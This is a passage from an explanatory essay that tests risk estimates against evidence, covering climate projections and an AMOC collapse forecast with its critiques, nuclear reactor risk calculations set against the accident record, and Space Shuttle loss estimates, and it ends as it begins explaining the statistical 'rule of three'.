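The best-known failure is a 1988 projection by James Hansen of NASA, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario Hansen considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that the model's response to a given forcing was roughly a fifth too strong. Hausfather and colleagues found the response consistent with observations once they allowed for the uncertainties.

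The score of 14 out of 17 is evidence about the physics. Ten out of 17 is a better guide to how well the projections worked as forecasts, because the higher score includes a correction based on emissions that nobody knew in advance. Passing was also easier for projections with a short record. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change, the IPCC's 2001 projection scored 0.81, but with a range from 0.15 to 0.98. Some models were also partly right by luck. Several from the 1970s ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which exaggerated the warming, but also left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, which reduced it.

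The early results are still impressive. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades, so anyone extending that trend would have predicted more cooling. The modellers predicted warming because they started from the mechanism.

The test covers only the global average, over a period in which the world warmed by about 1°C. A model that predicts this warming correctly could still be wrong about the fourth degree, especially if some part of the climate changes abruptly before then.

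### The upper end of climate sensitivity

*Climate sensitivity* is the warming that a doubling of CO2 would cause once the ocean has fully adjusted. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. That leaves a roughly 5% chance that the true value is above 5°C.

High values are harder to rule out than low ones because of feedbacks. On its own, a doubling of CO2 would warm the world by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Suppose each degree of warming causes a further f degrees through such feedbacks, which cause further warming in turn. The total is

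1.2 × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f)

If f is estimated at 0.6, the estimated total is 3°C. The total is one degree lower, 2°C, if f is actually 0.4, but three degrees higher, 6°C, if f is actually 0.8. Underestimating f by 0.2 therefore causes three times as large an error in the total as overestimating it by the same amount. The economist Martin Weitzman based an argument about climate policy on this long upper tail.

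Several kinds of evidence limit the tail. The IPCC combined studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and evidence of how temperature and CO2 changed together in the distant past. It judged that these were unlikely to all be biased in the same direction, so it didn't widen the combined range to allow for unknown errors. That choice is reasonable, but it rests on judgment. The 5% is a credence based on a great deal of data rather than an observed frequency, because we can observe the outcome on only one planet.

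### Ice sheets

If emissions are very high, the IPCC's likely range for sea level rise by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres above the 1995–2014 average. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. It gave these outcomes *low confidence*, which means that the evidence is limited or that experts disagree about it. Low confidence doesn't mean low probability, and the IPCC didn't estimate how probable these outcomes are.

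The doubt comes mainly from Antarctica, where floating ice shelves hold back many of the glaciers. If a shelf broke up, it might leave an ice cliff too tall to support its own weight. The cliff would collapse and expose another behind it, and the retreat could continue far inland. Glaciologists disagree about whether this would happen on a large scale, and nobody has watched it happen to a major Antarctic glacier. Satellites measure how much ice Antarctica is losing now, but we can't tell from a few decades of steady loss whether a faster process will begin.

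There may also be more than one threshold to look for. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, describes simulations in which the Greenland ice sheet has four stable states: today's ice sheet, ice only in the north, ice only in the south, and no ice. Changes between such states can take centuries or even millennia, according to *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space*, a 2025 review. An ice sheet could therefore pass a threshold long before anyone could tell from measurements.

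### The Atlantic overturning circulation

In the Atlantic, warm, salty water flows north near the surface, and colder, fresher water returns south at depth. This flow, the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), carries a great deal of heat north across the equator. According to *Atlantic overturning*, a 2023 review, a large change in the AMOC would affect sea level, Europe's climate, and the monsoons of India and the Sahel.

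The circulation partly sustains itself. It carries salt north, which makes the water there dense enough to sink once it cools, and the sinking keeps the flow going. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt. If this slows the circulation, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes less dense, and the circulation slows further. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed with a simple model that such a system can have two stable states, "on" and "off". It is still unclear whether the real Atlantic has two such states, though researchers have linked abrupt temperature jumps during the last ice age to switches in the circulation.

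Scientists have measured the flow continuously only since 2004, using moored instruments, satellites, and the electric currents that moving seawater induces in submarine cables. That record is still too short to detect a decline reliably. *Key drivers of large scale changes*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate that detecting one at 90% confidence would take 29 to 67 years of these measurements, or until sometime between 2033 and 2071.

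### A date for the collapse

To get around the short record, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in a region south of Greenland as a stand-in, or *fingerprint*, for the strength of the circulation (*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, 2023). To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the global average change.

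They then looked for *critical slowing down*. A marble in a steep bowl returns quickly to the bottom after a push. If the bowl gets shallower, the same push sends the marble further and it takes longer to come back. A system approaching a tipping point should behave in a similar way, with larger swings (higher variance) and a closer resemblance between one month and the next (higher autocorrelation). Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen described this with a standard equation for a system that can tip:

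dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

Here X is the fingerprint, A and m are constants, and σ dB is a random push. The number λ represents the pressure on the system. While λ is negative, X has a stable resting point, which disappears when λ reaches zero. Near the resting point, X recovers from a push at the rate α = 2√(A|λ|), and its variance is σ²/(2α). So if λ moves three-quarters of the way to zero, the recovery rate halves and the variance doubles.

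In 50-year stretches of data, the variance and autocorrelation rose above their earlier range around 1970. The researchers assumed that λ had moved towards zero in a straight line since 1924 and extended the line, which gave an estimated collapse date of 2057. Fitting the whole equation to the data gave 2065. To find the uncertainty, they used the fitted equation to simulate 1,000 records and estimated a date from each, which gave a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109.

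That interval has changed. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint of April 2023 gave a wider one, and the publisher's news release that July, reproduced in Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, put the earliest date at 2025. The researchers later found two coding errors and posted new code in an archive called *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024). The journal published their *Author Correction* in August 2025.

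| Version | Estimated year of collapse | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | 2057 or 2069 | 2034–2128 |
| News release, July 2023 | Mid-century | 2025–2095 |
| Current article | 2057 or 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Same, subtracting global warming once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Same, subtracting it three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

The choice of how much global warming to subtract matters more than the coding errors did. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted it twice because this best matched more direct estimates of the circulation for 1957–2004. Earlier researchers had subtracted it once, which delays the estimated collapse by 58 years. The main interval leaves out this uncertainty, because it shows only how much the date would vary by chance if the equation and the fingerprint were right.

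### Objections to the forecast

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the Ditlevsens' method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that cannot tip. The system's average drifted and its noise changed gradually. The method gave a collapse date for every record. It assumes that the system will tip, so it can estimate the date of a collapse but can't show whether one will happen.

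They also tried it on data from a simple model of the Atlantic that does tip but follows a slightly different equation. The estimated dates were generally too early, even though the Ditlevsens' equation seemed to fit the artificial data about as well as the real data. This weakens one of the main arguments for their equation, that it fitted the real data well.

The results for the real ocean depended heavily on the data. With the Ditlevsens' fingerprint, different temperature datasets gave dates from this century to after 3000. Including other published fingerprints extended the range beyond 4700, and some calculations gave no collapse at all. One cause is how researchers fill gaps in old ocean records. In the dataset the Ditlevsens used, this smooths the sparse early data more than the later data, so the variance rises partly for reasons unrelated to the ocean. The straight line is also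 doubtful. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that the warming effect of CO2 would keep growing at a steady rate only in a very-high-emissions scenario.

The Ditlevsens had already acknowledged that the collapse might be only partial, and that other mechanisms might be at work, which would make the real uncertainty larger than their interval. They don't seem to have published a reply apart from the correction. Morr and eight co-authors (2026) have since published another critique of the forecast.

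Ben-Yami and colleagues still accept some warning signs. They think that autocorrelation and the rate of recovery are more reliable than variance, and that both still show a loss of stability after allowing for errors in the data. Chen and Tung (2023) doubt even this. In *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, they re-examined an influential 2021 study by Niklas Boers, one of Ben-Yami's co-authors. They took climate models with no warning signs, sampled them as unevenly as people had sampled the real ocean, and found apparent warning signs. They also argue that two of Boers's eight indicators had the wrong sign.

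These criticisms leave very little support for a date in the 2050s or 2060s, but they don't show that the circulation is safe. *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024) acknowledges this after finding no sign of an imminent collapse.

### Newer evidence on the Atlantic

Other researchers have looked for physical warning signs instead of statistical ones. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, made the circulation collapse in a complex climate model by slowly adding fresh water. Before the collapse, the amount of fresh water the circulation carried across the Atlantic's southern boundary reached a minimum. Data for the real ocean suggest that this amount is moving towards such a minimum. This method avoids some of the statistical problems, but it assumes the real ocean would collapse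 in the same way as the simulated one.

Climate models generally agree that the circulation will weaken this century, but disagree about what happens after that. None of the latest-generation models that the IPCC assessed in 2021 showed an abrupt collapse before 2100. Yet the IPCC lowered its confidence in that result from high to medium, partly because the models leave out meltwater from Greenland. *A collapse of the AMOC in this century is unlikely* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025) reports on a February 2025 study in *Nature* that tested the circulation under extreme levels of greenhouse gases and fresh water. The circulation weakened but survived, sustained by the Southern Ocean. In *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* (2025), Stefan Rahmstorf objected that the study's title and the press releases were confusing.

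In *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026) added the missing meltwater to one climate model under a very high emissions scenario. The meltwater increased the circulation's average weakening this century by only 0.9 sverdrups (one sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water a second). By the end of the 2200s, it left a flow of about 3.5 sverdrups instead of 7.5. But the decline was gradual, and the circulation recovered within about 50 years when the researchers returned CO2 to its 2015 level and removed the extra meltwater.

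That is reassuring about a sudden, permanent collapse, but it comes from a single model and depends on what counts as a collapse. The weakened circulation came close to a common threshold, a loss of 80% of its pre-industrial strength, and Europe would feel the loss of heat whether or not scientists called it tipping.

Scientists disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation has already weakened. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, ran a detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream drifted north as the circulation weakened, then jumped 219 kilometres within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream has drifted north since 1993, which the researchers take as indirect evidence of weakening. But *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening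 of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The weakening is inferred from the measured drift, and a longer direct record of the circulation could confirm or refute it.

Some published probabilities in this field are just the share of climate models in which an event occurs. *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites estimates for an abrupt cooling of the North Atlantic south of Greenland, a smaller event than a collapse of the whole circulation. The estimated likelihood is 45.5% in one generation of models (five of eleven) and 36.4% in the next (four of eleven). Climate models share many equations and assumptions, so eleven of them are not like eleven independent trials, and their results can be compared with only one real outcome because there is only one Atlantic.

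### Which climate claims resemble accident estimates?

Claims about sea level differ in how well evidence supports them. Researchers have measured the rise since 1901. They infer from continued warming that it will go on for decades if emissions do, and this inference is well tested because they have checked earlier projections of warming against what happened. The claim that people caused most of the warming is also well tested, since it relies on similar physics and several independent observations support it. A rise of 2 metres by 2100 depends on ice processes that nobody has observed at the necessary scale, so an estimate of its probability is much closer to one for a rare technological accident.

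Estimates of the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C can be partly tested against ancient climates. A predicted date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation has no comparable test. Lohmann points out that forecasters of earthquakes or market crashes can check their methods on past events, but nobody can do so for a collapse caused by greenhouse gas emissions. The ice age record shows that abrupt changes are possible, but in a much colder world with far larger ice sheets. Engineers who calculate the chance of a reactor meltdown can at least count how often pumps and valves fail.

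## Calculated accident rates compared with the accident record

Reactor cores seldom melt, so engineers calculate how often to expect a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. They call this method *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), and nuclear power is the best place to test it. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and several had suffered serious fuel damage.

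### From a power cut to a damaged core

The analyst starts with an *initiating event*, a disturbance that the plant's safety systems have to deal with, and draws an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), use 0.05 times a year as an example of how often this might happen. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel goes on producing heat, so the plant still needs power to pump cooling water. Say it has two emergency generators, either of which can run the pumps, and each fails one time in 100. The tree then has three endings:

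| First generator | Second generator | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Fuel stays cool | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 |
| Fails | Works | Fuel stays cool | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000495 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005 |

This path leads to core damage about once in 200,000 years. Real plants have more defences, and a full assessment covers thousands of paths, including those that start with burst pipes, fires and earthquakes. The *core damage frequency* is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in serious damage to the fuel.

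The failure rate at each branch usually comes from a fault tree. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) lists some entries for an emergency pump, including a faulty control switch, too little power, and a valve that doesn't open. Engineers can check many of these inputs, and Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates used in PRAs generally agree with operating experience. NRC researchers also compared calculated reliability with the record for five types of safety system. The two were reasonably close for four types, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Early analysts even overestimated how often initiating events happen. So if calculated core damage frequencies are badly wrong, the most likely reasons are that analysts combine the inputs incorrectly or miss some paths to core damage.

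### When one cause defeats several systems

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the two generators fail independently. Suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that stops both, such as contaminated fuel or a mistake that a maintenance crew makes on both machines. Both generators then fail together about once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000, and this path to core damage becomes about eleven times as frequent. Adding a third generator would help much less than multiplying by another 0.01 would imply, because it would run on the same contaminated fuel.

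The physicist Suvrat Raju gives an extreme example. As Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, explains, the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance that exactly 12 would fail is

13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 ≈ 10⁻¹¹

or about once in 85 billion years. In March 2011 a single tsunami disabled all but one.

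Raju calls this calculation naive, and no competent analyst would publish it. Analysts have allowed for shared causes since the 1970s, but an allowance based on everyday faults, such as bad fuel, is little help in estimating the risk from a wave that floods the whole site. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018) add that assessments typically treat one reactor at a time, in otherwise normal surroundings, and assume that staff maintain a good safety culture. At Fukushima, fuel melted in three reactors after an earthquake and tsunami that also devastated the surrounding area.

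Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, describe a less obvious kind of dependence. Analysts multiply the rate of initiating events by the share of the time that the safety systems are out of action. This works only if initiating events are no more common during those periods than at other times. If the systems are down 1% of the time and initiating events happen 0.05 times a year on average, the product is 0.0005 a year. But maintenance can both take safety systems out of service and disturb the plant. If initiating events are five times as frequent during that 1% of the time as at other times, the correct figure is about 0.0024 a year, nearly five times as high. Wortman and colleagues argue that calculated core damage frequencies are usually too low for this reason, and that plant records contain too little data to correct them.

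### The Rasmussen report

As early as 1953, General Electric tried to calculate the probability of a disaster at the Hanford plutonium reactors in Washington State, but it gave up within eight months. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400* that the staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure, and that the statisticians and engineers didn't understand each other's fields.

Fault trees, which engineers had developed for missiles and aircraft, made another attempt possible. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a three-year study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called the Rasmussen report, estimated that core damage would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. According to the press release, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less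 likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the report greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because Rasmussen's team had been unable to quantify shared-cause failures. The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979 and told Congress that it no longer regarded the report's estimate of the overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It still supported wider use of PRA and allowed its staff to use the numbers to compare designs.

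Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Until then, regulators had worried mainly about a large pipe suddenly breaking. NRC historian Tom Wellock points out in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk. The accident revived interest in the team's method, which the agency had recently told its staff to treat with caution.

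PRA has had other successes of this kind. Assessments in the 1980s showed the danger of losing all electrical power at a plant, and in 1988 the NRC required US plants to be able to withstand such a blackout for a set time. A broadly similar blackout happened at Fukushima 23 years later, although a tsunami caused it. PRA has a much better record of identifying how accidents can happen than of estimating how often they will, which is harder.

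### Raju's test

Raju compared the accident rates published by reactor vendors and operators with the number of accidents that had happened. The published core damage frequencies were 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for the French EPR, 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for the American AP1000, and 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India. The highest of these means one accident in about 1.4 million reactor-years.

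To measure the accident rate, Raju counted accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel at commercial reactors. There were eight: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979, though his table has 1977), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima. Commercial reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2012, so the rate was about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one accident in 1,906 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima once gives six accidents, or one in 2,541 reactor-years.

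To see whether chance could explain the gap, Raju assumed that accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of n accidents in T reactor-years is then

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × exp(−λT) ÷ n!

Before looking at the record, he treated every value of λ as equally likely, an assumption known as a flat prior. He then used Bayes's rule to update the probability of each value, given the number of accidents. If λ₀ is a vendor's figure and λ₀T is small, the probability that the true rate is no higher than λ₀ comes to roughly

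(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (n + 1)!

For the EPR, λ₀T is 0.0108, so at that rate one would expect about a hundredth of an accident in the whole history of nuclear power. The formula gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁴ with eight accidents and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ with six.

Raju insists that six is the wrong count of accidents, because all three damaged reactors at Fukushima contributed to the total of reactor-years. His argument is right for calculating an average rate. But his formula assumes that accidents are independent, and the three at Fukushima had the same cause, so six is the better count for judging how strong the evidence is.

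A larger problem is that no EPR or AP1000 had entered service by 2012. The record shows that the world's existing reactors had an accident rate far above 10⁻⁶, but the vendors' claims were about new designs. Raju tried to account for this by letting safety improve exponentially with experience. This raised the probability that the EPR figure is right to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is still negligible. However, he assumed in advance that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the early days, and the EPR figure is more than 700 times lower than the average rate in the record. Anyone who already believed that the new designs were hundreds of times safer would reject that assumption.

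The accident record is therefore consistent with the vendors' figures but does not support them. The calculation is a buyer's only evidence for any of the 700-fold improvement.

Raju also doubts that the vendors believed their own estimates. Indian law capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. At an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ a year, fair insurance for that amount would cost about 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, which is trivial for a power station. Yet the vendors refused to accept even this limited liability. Their refusal is some evidence for Raju's view, but a company might also refuse because it feared lawsuits or because a future government might ignore the cap. Raju notes that an accident could do about a thousand times as much damage as the cap covers, and that some estimates of the damage from Fukushima are as high as $200 billion.

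### The regulator's reply

After Fukushima, several researchers estimated accident rates from the worldwide record, and critics asked why the rates in US risk assessments were so much lower. Siu and colleagues wrote their guide partly in response.

Their main objection is that the world's reactors aren't *exchangeable*, meaning alike enough for the record of some to count as evidence about the others. Reactors differ in design, operators and site hazards, and their owners have changed them over the years, often because of an accident or a risk assessment. Recent assessments of 61 US reactors give core damage frequencies from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, averaging about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The range for new designs is 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

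There are good reasons to exclude Chernobyl. Its reactor could surge in power as its cooling water boiled away, and it lacked the strong containment building that US plants have. Excluding Fukushima is harder to justify, because reactors of the same General Electric type also operate in the United States. Siu and colleagues cite an estimate based only on reactors with Fukushima's type of containment or its successor, which had three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years. That rate, about 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, is the highest of the published rates they list. The lowest, for US plants away from the coast, is 1 × 10⁻⁴. An analyst can therefore change the estimate 20-fold by choosing a different reference class.

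Some of the regulator's case is also circular, since part of the evidence that US plants differ so much in risk comes from the probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) themselves. Siu and colleagues go further and write that PRAs "do not make predictions". They compare a PRA to a calculation that seven is the most likely total for two dice, which a roll of twelve wouldn't refute. They are right about a single roll, but after many rolls a gambler can tell whether the stated odds were correct.

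One can also test the calculations across plants that differ, by multiplying each plant's calculated accident frequency by its years of operation and adding up the results. If the calculations are right, the total should be close to the number of accidents. But this test takes a long time. Siu and colleagues put the total for the US fleet at about 0.005 accidents a year, or one in 200 years. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the country would have about a 60% chance of having no accidents in a given decade.

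### Does the record contradict 5 × 10⁻⁵?

A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is much higher than the vendors' figures, so it is easier to reconcile with the record. Over 15,247 reactor-years it implies 0.76 accidents worldwide. The United States had one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years, against an expected 0.19. The formula for P(n) gives the chance of seeing at least as many accidents as there were:

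| Record | Accidents expected | Accidents counted | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, all three Fukushima reactors | 0.76 | 8 | 1 in 700,000 |
| World, Fukushima counted once | 0.76 | 6 | 1 in 7,000 |
| World, only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 0.76 | 3 | 1 in 24 |
| United States | 0.19 | 1 | 1 in 6 |

Worldwide, the conflict between the calculated rates and the accident record is severe if we count eight accidents and still serious if we count six. It is much weaker with three, the count used in one of the studies that Siu and colleagues cite. The count depends mostly on what qualifies as core damage. The 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kilograms of fuel, and it isn't clear that this meets the NRC's definition, which requires damage to enough of the core to threaten public health if the radioactive material escaped.

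The count of large releases of radioactivity depends even more on the definition used. Raju counts five. Sornette and colleagues count two to four, because they leave out Three Mile Island, where little radioactive iodine escaped. Siu and colleagues count only Chernobyl, because their category covers releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate, and at Fukushima the evacuation began before the release.

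One accident in the United States is not very surprising at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and it would not be surprising at 5 × 10⁻⁴ either. At the higher rate, the expected number of accidents is 1.9, and the chance of having one or none is 43%. We therefore can't tell from the US record whether the average calculated rate is right or ten times too low. Siu and colleagues estimate from the same record that the rate is probably between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁴, an 80-fold range.

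Even that range depends on the prior. It matches the range obtained by assuming beforehand that each tenfold step in the rate is equally likely, so that a rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ is as plausible as one between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. On that assumption, there is about a 17% chance that the true rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁵. Raju's flat prior puts ten times as much weight on the higher of those two steps, which lowers the chance to less than 2%. The choice of prior matters here because the estimate rests on only one accident. Raju's conclusion about the vendors' figures rests on eight, so it hardly depends on which of the two priors is used.

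Comparing today's calculated rate with accidents from decades ago is also a little unfair. In the mid-1990s, US assessments that included fires and earthquakes averaged about 1 × 10⁻⁴, twice the current figure. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to safer plants and partly to better models, which change the estimate but not the real danger.

Raju is right that nobody should use calculated rates of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ as if experience had confirmed them. The worldwide accident record makes even 5 × 10⁻⁵ look too low for the average reactor of the past. As Siu and colleagues argue, that record doesn't settle the rate for a particular US plant today. But they haven't shown that the calculated rate is accurate, and the US record is too short to confirm it.

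### How much the calculations vary

If the accident record can't be used to check a calculated rate, the rate can still be compared with other analysts' results, which often differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American group critical of the industry's safety record, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and the same owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but recalculation reduced the ratio to two.

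Lochbaum, who worked for the same group, looked at ten serious safety violations since 2000 for which both the NRC and the plant's owner had calculated the added risk. The owners' estimates averaged about 13% of the NRC's. For the ten most significant events of 1969–1979, the average had been about 12%, so decades of better models and data had barely narrowed the gap. Lochbaum's selection probably exaggerates the gap, because a violation is rated serious only when the NRC's estimate is high. Even so, owners have an obvious interest in a low estimate, and the models seem flexible enough for them to produce one.

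The published uncertainty ranges don't fully reflect such disagreements. In most of the full assessments from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the top of the range was nearly ten times the bottom, or more. Those ranges typically cover doubt about the inputs, such as how often a pump fails, but leave out doubt about the model itself and anything outside its scope, such as sabotage. More recent US assessments usually give no numerical range.

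Analysts have also repeatedly found that they had left out something important. Rasmussen's team gave fire only cursory treatment, even though a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many safety systems in 1975, the year the report came out. For years analysts studied reactors running at full power, until a French team showed that the risk during shutdowns could be comparable. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that PRA specialists blame such omissions for the gap between calculated and observed accident rates, and see nothing wrong with the method in general. They may well be right, but someone who lives near a reactor cares about the total risk, including the risk from accidents that nobody modelled.

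### How bad the accidents are

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each count as one accident in core damage frequency, although Chernobyl did far more harm. Wheatley and colleagues measured cost instead. They collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 at nuclear facilities of all kinds, including mines and fuel plants, and estimated the damage in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for each death.

Accidents costing at least $20 million became much less frequent from the 1970s onwards, relative to the number of reactors. The rate fell markedly after Chernobyl and then levelled off. The typical accident also became cheaper, with the median cost falling from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents became more extreme. Since 1980, the chance that an accident in this group costs more than x million dollars has been roughly

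(20 ÷ x)^0.55

A tenfold increase in cost therefore makes an accident only about 3.5 times rarer. The combined damage from accidents in each tenfold band of cost is nearly three times that of the band below, so a few giant accidents cause most of the damage. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

With a tail this heavy, the average cost of an accident is infinite unless there is a limit to how costly one can be. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of $1.5 billion a year worldwide if Fukushima is about as bad as an accident can get, and $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher. We can't tell from the record which limit is right, because no accident large enough to rule out the lower one has happened.

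They suggest that safety improvements after Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. The evidence for such a change is mixed. They acknowledge that part of the fall in the median may reflect better reporting of small accidents. Sornette and colleagues, using an older database of 99 accidents, found fewer accidents over time but no significant change in the distribution of costs. Both groups found a heavy tail. Sornette and colleagues also compared their data with the curve from the Rasmussen report and concluded that the calculations had underestimated the frequency of accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. That comparison is loose, because the database includes facilities other than power reactors.

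Wheatley and colleagues estimate a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous. Like Raju's rate, this projection assumes that the future will resemble the record. Unlike a core damage frequency, it includes causes that nobody thought to model, if they have already caused accidents.

### Aircraft batteries and the Space Shuttle

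Calculated rates have also been too low outside nuclear power. Before the Boeing 787 entered service, Boeing estimated that its lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. Raju notes that it happened twice in the first 52,000 hours. At Boeing's rate, one would have expected about 0.005 such events.

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

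The managers' figure didn't come from a full PRA. NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s but, as Bartel describes, backed away from them because the numbers were so uncertain. The managers would have done better to start from the record of similar rockets. Feynman cited a safety officer who had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The officer thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

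The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%, so their estimate fits the record well. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million, so that estimate was almost certainly too low.

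The flights didn't all carry the same risk either. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts reconstructed the risk of earlier flights using a modern probabilistic risk assessment and what they had learned from 30 years of flying. They estimated it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and most of the improvement came after engineers learned from the two losses what to fix. The overall rate of 1 in 68 is therefore too low for the early flights and too high for the last ones.

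The reconstruction benefits from hindsight about which parts had failed. It also implies that the early crews were lucky. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss was only about 8%. On several of those flights, hot gas damaged the booster seals, the fault that later destroyed *Challenger*, and managers took each safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable.

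## What can be learned from a catastrophe that has not happened

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other. That is some evidence that the risk is low, because if such wars were frequent, one would probably have happened by now. But the record covers only 81 years, and that much time could easily pass without a nuclear war even if they happened once a century on average.

### The rule of three

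Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

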